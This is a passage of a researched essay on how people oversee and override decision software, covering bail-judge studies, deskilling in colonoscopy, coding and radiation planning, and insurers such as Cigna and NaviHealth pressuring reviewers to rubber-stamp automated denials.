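The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

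These judges had little chance to learn anything useful about a defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked questions. The call workers in Allegheny County had far more information to work with.

Public pressure changed how often judges followed the algorithm but did not improve the results. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants. The rate returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

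Judges may also return to old habits once a tool is no longer new. In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the effects using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and over time the judges drifted back towards their earlier practice.

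The Kentucky study measured releases, missed court dates and crime before trial, but did not evaluate individual overrides. Missed court dates and crime rose along with releases, so the drift back may not have been a mistake, depending on how much weight one gives to keeping people out of jail.

Later research in Kentucky suggests that the form of the advice matters as well as its content. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. For borderline defendants, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed what judges did even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. If so, judges may follow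 a recommendation without being persuaded by it.

### Merchants who knew the new products

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran an experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's stock recommendations. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the merchants overrode the tool 71.24% of the time, and these overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

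Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones. This is probably because the tool learns from past sales, and a new product has few. For an old product, the sales history already contains most of what a merchant knows, so an override mainly adds the merchant's mistakes.

This would also explain why the merchants lost money overall despite having real expertise, since they used it even on products where it wasn't useful. Store managers in another study described by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet seemed to have enough extra information to raise profits by using their discretion.

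### Why operators may never find out

People often see only the result of the action they took. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends whether to do a biopsy. The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only by ordering the biopsy, which removes tissue for a laboratory to test.

Suppose the software recommends a biopsy for 100 patients. The doctor agrees for 60 of them, and 30 of those turn out to have cancer. The doctor overrides the other 40. If none of those 40 patients has cancer, the doctor has spared them a needless procedure. If 20 do, the doctor has missed 20 cancers and chosen no better than at random. The laboratory results are the same in both cases, because only the first 60 patients are tested, and half of them have cancer.

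In the model, the doctor cares mainly about the patient at hand and revises their opinion of the machine sensibly whenever a result comes in. Even so, the doctor may keep overruling the machine occasionally forever without learning which of them is better, or may wrongly conclude that the machine is better. Repeated overrides can therefore come from a lack of feedback, without any dislike of machines. In *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, an article by the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, Gurkan argues that people need to learn from a machine continually, not just selectively.

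The same problem affects bail judges. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so judges never see when they have detained someone wrongly, though they may well hear about it when they wrongly release someone. This gives judges a reason to overestimate how well their strict overrides work.

Researchers face the same gap in the data. When Angelova and colleagues assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. They got a useful answer only because the court assigned judges to cases roughly at random. Some judges released nearly everyone in a given risk group, so the behavior of those defendants shows roughly what the defendants detained by stricter judges would have done. Grimon and Mills avoided the problem because their hospital records covered all the children.

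Testing whether it helps to reject a recommendation is easier for a welder than for a doctor, who can't both do and not do the same biopsy. A welder who thinks a preset is too hot can run one bead at the preset and another at the lower setting on scrap from the same job, then cut both open to compare them.

### Recommendations that allow for being ignored

Most software that recommends a plan is designed as if people will follow it completely. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this can be a serious mistake when one decision leads to another. In their model, the operator follows each recommendation with a certain probability and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The software then calculates which advice gives the best result given this behaviour.

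Suppose a strong new drug gives patients an average health score of 100 if the doctor also orders regular blood tests, but zero otherwise. The usual drug gives 60. Software designed for doctors who follow every recommendation will recommend the strong drug and then the tests. But if the doctor follows each recommendation only half the time, a quarter of the patients get both, a quarter get the strong drug without the tests, and half stay on the usual drug. The average is then 55, lower than the 60 they would get without the software. Recommending a milder drug that gives 75 without tests would be better, because it would raise the average to 67.5.

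Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that in some situations even rare departures from a plan can make the results arbitrarily worse than either the plan or the usual practice. They tested their method for taking such departures into account only in simulations, but Alibaba has tried something similar in its warehouses, changing the recommended box when workers seemed more likely than not to overrule it. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

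This approach has a drawback when the operator is supposed to check the software. A doctor who sees only the milder drug can't tell that the software rated the strong one higher. A doctor who would have done the blood tests also gets worse advice because other doctors skip them. It would be safer to show both options and say that the strong drug depends on the tests.

### When discretion is worth its cost

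Whether overrides do more good than harm depends partly on who makes them, but it can be hard to identify the operators who use discretion well and give it only to them. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but they could not reliably tell which judges these were, even with about 600 cases per judge. Neither years of experience nor override rates distinguished them from the rest.

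It is easier to identify the kinds of cases where operators tend to know more. The car-parts retailer could let merchants override freely on new products and ask for strong reasons on old ones. A hospital could let clinicians override freely when a patient's condition is missing from the software's data. This works only if the operator's extra information predicts the outcome. The bail judges had plenty of information that the algorithm did not use, and most of them made worse decisions with it.

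Operators also need a chance to learn which of their overrides worked. A bail judge who has five minutes and a short written report, and who never learns what a detained person would have done if released, will struggle to improve on an algorithm. Welders get much better feedback, so their overrides may well help more often than judges' do, at least on unusual joints, though nobody seems to have measured this.

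## How regular use changes skill

An operator who can correct a tool's mistakes today may find them harder to correct after a year of working with the tool. Bainbridge expected this to happen to plant operators who no longer controlled the process by hand. But people can do worse without a tool for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

People who do a task poorly without the software may have forgotten how to do it because they rarely practise. They may still know how, but be so used to help that they look less carefully or give up sooner without it. Or they may never have learned, because the software did the task while they were training. Strictly speaking, only forgetting is deskilling, but researchers often use the word for reduced effort too, since the two can look the same in a single test.

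To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to measure skill before the tool is introduced, record how hard people try, and test them without the tool more than once.

| Explanation | Skill before the tool | First unaided test | Later unaided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Good | Poor results despite normal effort | Improve with practice, probably faster than the first time |
| Reduced effort | Good | Less time spent looking, or more tasks skipped | Improve almost at once if the operator has a reason to try |
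| Never-skilling | None | Worse results than people trained without the tool | Improve only with proper training |

The explanations can also overlap, because an operator who stops trying also stops practising. Most studies lack at least one of these measurements.

### The fall in detection in Poland

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the live video. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study. The software was on for some days and off for others, and the researchers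 mainly analysed examinations done without it.

In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53–0.89).

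Forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and the number of unaided examinations they performed had fallen by only about a fifth. If the software caused the fall in detection, reduced attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when they had to work without help. But the study had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, that withdrawal time could strongly affect detection. A shorter withdrawal time would also have been a direct sign of reduced effort.

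The clinics' work also changed in other ways. They performed 795 of these examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software on. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. According to Budzyń and colleagues, the number rose mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Some of the extra examinations therefore replaced screening work, so the doctors' total workload may have grown less than the number of examinations did. But the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients were having the examination.

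Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before its introduction and 22.4% without it afterwards. If the only change had been that doctors relaxed when the software was off, one would expect them to do at least as well with it on as they had originally. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, although the difference from the earlier rate may be chance (odds ratio 0.80, 0.63–1.02). Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that trials exaggerate the benefit of such software because using it has already made the doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison.

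Detection fell most at the clinics where it had been highest. At one clinic, it fell from 39.7% to about 28%. Part of the drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063 per examination. This is only mildly reassuring, because advanced adenomas are so rare that the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of about half.

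### Why Norway and Japan found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. Six were experienced, having performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) and judged it to be 5 mm or larger.

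Experienced doctors found a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before using the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds ratio between the two unaided periods was 0.93 (0.76–1.12). The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. Most of the increase that remained came from a change in who did the examinations. The three doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start performed only 56 examinations between them in the last period, which raised the group's average. After allowing for differences between the doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79–1.34).

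The Polish and Norwegian results differ less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the interval ranges from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise. The Polish interval ranges from 17% to 26%, a fall throughout. A true fall from 28% to 24% would be consistent with both. If the two studies had measured the same effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 7% of the time.

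They did not measure quite the same thing, however:

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | 53, no beginners |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma or cancer | Any polyp that looked 5 mm or larger | Any adenoma |
| When doctors worked unaided | On days when the software was off | Before and after a period of using it | In rooms without the software |
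| Length of the comparison | About 6 months | Up to about 2 years | 3 years |
| Change in unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | No decline |

If doctors became slightly less careful, they would probably miss the smallest growths first. Only the Polish measure, not the Norwegian one, would show this. It would also fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland.

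The Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software. If so, the cause was reduced effort rather than forgetting. But the two studies also differ in country, software and patients, so comparing them cannot show whether this is right.

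The experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with the software than without it. Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked it, and its warning sound annoyed several of them. Doctors who took little notice of the software had little reason to become dependent on it, so their results may be weak evidence about doctors who do rely on it.

Differences between patients could have hidden a decline among the less experienced doctors. In the last period their patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences make polyps more likely. These doctors were also still learning, so any improvement over the roughly 17 months between the first and last periods could have hidden a decline too. For experienced doctors, the mix of patients probably made any decline look larger. Fewer of their patients were returning for a check after earlier polyps or cancer, and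 such patients often have new polyps.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,356 examinations with detection software and 2,356 without it at one Japanese hospital, where half of the rooms had the software. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept improving in unaided examinations over three years. The others neither improved nor declined. This is reassuring about steady, long-term use, but the study had no group of doctors who never used the software, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, praised the study but noted that the research team included developers of the software.

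Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that the doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers in the unaided examinations but only 16 in the aided ones. They suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for the software to make much difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. That is plausible, but it weakens their own study, because unmeasured differences that could nearly double the number of cancers could also hide a modest change in skill.

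Evidence is weaker still for never-skilling, in which trainees who see the software's boxes never learn to look for themselves. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with such software to doctors who had trained conventionally. Those who had trained with it later did better on quality measures when working independently, and they may even have learned what to look for from the boxes. The study does not support the fear of never-skilling, but it covered only six doctors, so differences in their talent or teaching could explain the result.

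The fall in Poland is therefore a reason to measure unaided performance elsewhere, but it does not show how much skill a doctor will lose.

### Learning with an assistant

In experiments on learning, researchers can assign people to use a tool or work without it, which removes much of the uncertainty about patients and workload. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran such an experiment at the AI company Anthropic with 52 software engineers. All knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

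The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The largest difference was on debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Four of the 26 engineers without the assistant did not finish the second program, but the group still learned more. Shen and Tamkin think this is because its members ran into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves.

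The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant, and sorted 24 of them into six groups:

| What the engineer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
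| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged 69%, about the same as the engineers without an assistant. Asking for explanations may therefore preserve learning. But people chose their own way of using the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn or already better at it. The scores for individual groups mean little because the groups were as small as two people.

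Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. At every level of experience, engineers without the assistant scored higher on the quiz. The material was new to all of them, so the trial measured how well they learned a new skill, not whether they lost an existing one. It shows that experienced people can also miss out on learning when their work changes. Participants took the quiz straight after the task, so the trial did not measure how much they remembered later.

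*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment in which 55 students tried to recall a line of code from their own work, first immediately afterwards and then again later. In the first test, 85% of those who had worked without AI recalled a line accurately, against 48% of those who had used it. In the later test, 41% of the AI users could not recall any line, against 4% of the others. Forgetting the exact wording of code is not serious in itself, but someone who cannot remember what they handed in will probably struggle to check it.

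In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to separate ability from willingness to keep going. In three online experiments with 1,222 people, only some participants had a chatbot while they practised. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

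| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, without AI throughout | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The effect measured in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who could not solve at least three of the practice problems, but weak participants with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment screened people with a test before the practice instead, and the difference in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

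In each experiment, extra skipping can explain at most about half of the gap in solved problems. The rest comes from wrong answers, which could result from less practice or less care. The results suggest both reduced effort and missed learning, but participants had little reason to try hard on a short online test that paid a flat fee. A doctor or welder doing real work might behave differently. The researchers tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

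As in the coding trial, how people used AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same share as people who never had the chatbot. Here too, participants chose how to use the chatbot.

AI can also improve learning. In a proctored trial, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who studied with AI scored higher on a test taken without it. The extra gain was about a quarter of what a study session without AI added, and a smaller gain remained a week later. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, the students who benefited were mostly those who asked for explanations, while those who had the AI write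 text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

These trials are short, and records of practice over years are rare. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose activity suggested that AI was replacing their practice generally improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. The records cannot show whether this is because the ban selects people who use AI to learn or because talented programmers improve whatever they do.

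### Lost skill at work

The most detailed account of experienced workers comes from cancer treatment, where radiation planners decide how to deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 doctors, physicists, planners and administrators in a hospital group that had introduced software to draft these treatment plans. The study included 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 observed sessions in which people explained their thinking aloud as they worked.

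With the software, planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly. But one planner who used to draft three or four alternatives by hand now often stopped at one or two, because the software's plan looked good enough. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the software, those planners took longer than they used to.

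Some of this is reduced effort, since people chose to draft fewer alternatives. Some of it sounds like forgetting, and one participant said they had "unlearned" methods they used to know by heart. The comments are worth taking seriously as evidence that skilled people noticed a change in themselves, but they don't show how large it was, because the exercise was informal and the researchers did not time anyone's manual planning before the software arrived. Several experienced doctors adapted better than others, becoming more careful in unusual cases, and one ignored the software's plan altogether when a patient's anatomy was complicated.

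*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm whose software had for years automated the accounting of fixed assets, such as machines and buildings. The accountants did not notice that they no longer understood the task well enough to do it properly until the firm stopped using the software. Managers had missed the problem because the work was still getting done. The researchers describe a vicious circle in which people who rely on software pay less attention to what it is doing, check its results less and let their own knowledge fade, which makes them rely on it more.

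This is stronger evidence of lost ability than the Polish study, because the accountants had to do the work and struggled. But it comes from one firm, and the researchers reconstructed much of what happened after the fact. Never-skilling may also explain some of the difficulty, since any accountant who joined after the software arrived would have had no skill to lose.

Research on pilots suggests that people lose some parts of a skill more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding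 on the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

However, manual skill suffers from long disuse. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible, since a pilot can lose some precision and still control an aircraft adequately. Neither study followed pilots from before they used automation, so both compare pilots with different habits and don't measure how much skill any one pilot lost.

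### What this may mean for welders

A synergic welding machine chooses the voltage, but the welder still controls the torch and the weld pool, so there is little reason to expect manual skill to fade. The pilots' results suggest that the thinking the machine has taken over is more likely to fade. Welders who rarely choose a voltage may become slower to recognise that a poor bead comes from the setting rather than their technique, or less sure whether to raise or lower the voltage.

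A welder who has only used presets may never have learned to find the voltage by hand. Beginners who use presets avoid the bad arcs that come with finding it themselves, much as the engineers avoided errors by using the assistant. But beginners who don't have to struggle with the settings may have more attention left for the torch and the weld pool, and learn those sooner. Both effects could occur in the same person.

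The colonoscopy figures don't show how much skill a welder would lose. A doctor working without the software must search for something that may not be there, while a welder working without a preset can see or hear when something is wrong with the arc. Adaptive systems and welding robots also take over movement and much of the monitoring, so their operators are more like the long-haul pilots.

A welding school could test for never-skilling fairly cheaply. It could teach one group with presets and another with separate controls for voltage and wire speed, for the same number of hours, and then have both groups weld an unfamiliar joint on a machine without presets. A factory testing for forgetting would need to measure experienced welders before it bought the new machines and again a year later. Inspecting the welds and asking the welders to explain each adjustment would show whether they had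 lost the reasoning or only some speed.

### Whether the loss matters

People have good reasons to let some skills go. Practising a task that software does reliably takes time from other things, and few people would give up a calculator to maintain their long division. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues agree that organisations have to let obsolete skills fade to benefit from technology, but they object when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand.

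The harm from losing skill depends partly on how often people work without the tool. Zhou cites pooled results from 44 colonoscopy trials in which detection software raised the adenoma detection rate by 8 points, from 36.7% to 44.7%. If the software adds 8 points when it is on, but using it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, average detection improves as long as the software is on for more than 43% of examinations. A clinic that uses it for every patient gains the full 8 points and loses only when the equipment fails. In the Polish figures, however, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than before even with the software on, so no amount of use would make up for the loss. The argument for accepting the loss therefore depends on which estimate of the benefit is right.

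Supervising the software also takes skill, even if the software never breaks down. Suppose an operator used to correct 40% of its wrong answers and now corrects only 20%. If the software is right 90% of the time, 20 more errors go uncorrected in every 1,000 cases. If it is right 99% of the time, two more do. This loss of skill therefore matters less as the software improves, and where operators already introduce more errors than they correct, it is hard to justify preserving their skill just so that they can check each case. The harm from an outage, however, depends on how well people can work without the software, regardless of its usual accuracy.

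Supervising may not require every part of the old skill. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because they expect remembering exact wording to matter less as AI writes more code. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need to tell whether the AI's code is right. The assistant's users trailed the others most on debugging. If that result holds over longer periods, the tool weakens the part of the skill that its users most need to keep. Some Anthropic employees worry about losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code.

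Welding skills can be divided in a similar way. A welder can safely forget how many inches of wire per minute each amp requires, because the chart will still be there. But welders still need to recognise when a preset is too hot for a vertical joint, because the machine does not detect which way the joint is facing. It is less clear whether they can learn to recognise a bad setting without having chosen some settings themselves. If welders learn to judge settings by choosing them, the people who will supervise the machine may still need to practise this skill, even though it looks obsolete. Liu and colleagues make the same point about fractions, which a calculator can handle but students must understand before they can learn algebra.

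## Time, authority and liability at work

Operators who have kept all their skills still need time to use them, and the employer usually decides how much time they get. The employer also sets the targets and decides what happens to people who often disagree with the software. A company can therefore require a doctor to make every decision, yet organise the work in a way that makes this impossible.

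### Reviewing a claim in 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx in these reviews. The system compares each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts it, and flags claims that do not match. Former employees said that the company's doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One said that 50 refusals took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

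At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Nobody has published how long a proper check of these claims would take, but Cigna's figures for other decisions allow a rough comparison. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) examined company spreadsheets from early 2022 that gave a "handle time" for each kind of case.

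| Decision | Time per case |
|---|---|
| PxDx refusal | 1.2 seconds |
| Most drug requests | 2 to 5 minutes |
| Prior authorisation | 4 minutes |
| Hospital discharge | 4.5 minutes |

Cigna said that the handle times were averages. Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases there for more than 15 years, said they were maximums. She also said colleagues told her they could not do a good job in four minutes. At four minutes each, the 300,000 PxDx refusals would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for two months. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about four years of full-time work at the same rate.

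Cigna also had a financial reason not to review these claims properly. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay for a minor test than to refuse it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. A review costing a few hundred dollars would have more than cancelled that saving, so the plan made financial sense only if the doctors did very little.

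The number of wrong refusals is harder to establish. ProPublica reports that Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, but one case does not give an error rate. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, so appeals would have exposed few mistakes. If the list was nearly always right, slower reviews might have changed few decisions, but in that case the list was making the decisions, and Cigna should have said so.

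Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company added that most patients pay nothing extra when it refuses a claim, and that PxDx uses neither AI nor an algorithm. Whether PxDx uses either has little bearing on who decides. A stored list that pairs procedures with diagnoses is about as simple as the stored curve in a welding machine, and people can defer to either. The welder can at least watch the arc, but Cigna's doctors saw no patient records, according to former colleagues.

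### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated its PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans' plain language does not allow an algorithm to decide, even if a medical director "pushes the button". He also wrote that, on the patients' account, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

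Drozd did not find that Cigna had worked this way, because at that stage of a case a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. On one point where he did look at evidence, he found that Cigna had not used PxDx to review the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. He also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. In its formal answer about a month later, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

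The case has not yet gone to trial. On 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna have until 11 January 2027 to oppose this and the patients until 15 March to reply. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

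### Targets that reward agreement

Extra time does not help much if the employer penalises people for using it to disagree with the software. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the medical news site STAT, investigated NaviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with others in a database of 6 million. Case managers, including trained therapists, follow the patients and can press for a longer stay, but a company doctor makes the final decision.

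On paper, two professionals can depart from the prediction. But internal documents show that case managers had a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022, tightened to less than 1% in 2023. Under the 2023 target, ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay no more than 101 days in total, so if one needed five extra days, the others had to leave a combined four days early. Former case managers said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the longer stay. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that NaviHealth fired her partly for missing the target and partly for late paperwork.

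A target this tight would penalise case managers even if the software's predictions were right on average. Suppose patients need an average of 17 days, as predicted, with a standard deviation of 6 days. A case manager with 27 patients who lets each one stay exactly as long as necessary will exceed the target about 44% of the time by chance. With 300 patients, the figure is still about 31%. Case managers can meet the target reliably only by sending some patients home early.

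NaviHealth said it based the target on company-wide data and did not apply it to individual patients or judge employees on it alone. Over many thousands of patients, chance differences would average out. But the former case managers said supervisors held them personally to the target. UnitedHealth also denied giving staff incentives to use the tool to refuse care, and said medical directors decide according to Medicare's criteria.

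A lawsuit in Minnesota may settle part of this dispute. The National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether nH Predict "was designed to supplant physician decision-making". The court refused the plaintiffs' request for documents about employee incentives. That makes the case harder to understand, because a tool designed only to advise can still determine the outcome when employees' jobs depend on agreeing with it.

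Day faced this pressure at Cigna even though nurses, not software, made the recommendations. Doctors had to approve any refusal. She described a nurse who recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck as unnecessary, when the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan. Catching such errors took time. Rucker and Armstrong worked out that the company's productivity score closely matched the number of cases multiplied by their handle times, divided by the hours worked. In 2020 Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. A doctor who handled only cases with a four-minute handle time could spend about 5 minutes 40 seconds on each and still score 70%.

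The score gave no extra credit for finding that the scan was of a hip. Day said that she and others asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell them. Cigna replied that it expects thorough and independent reviews, and that it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing. It also argued that pressure to work faster would not encourage refusals, because approving a claim is quicker. Day and another former doctor said refusing was quicker, because the nurse had already written the refusal and the doctor only had to paste it in. If they are right, a speed target in practice rewards doctors for agreeing with whoever wrote the draft. The same would apply to a clinician signing a scribe's note.

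### Who can stop the work

Operators also need to know what they may do while a disagreement is unresolved. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Bannon, 2023), in the Wall Street Journal, describes a case involving Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California whose patient triggered a sepsis alert. Beebe thought the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can also cause the high white blood cell count that the software associates with infection. Hospital rules required nurses to follow a set procedure after such an alert. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this carried a small risk of infection and added to the bill.

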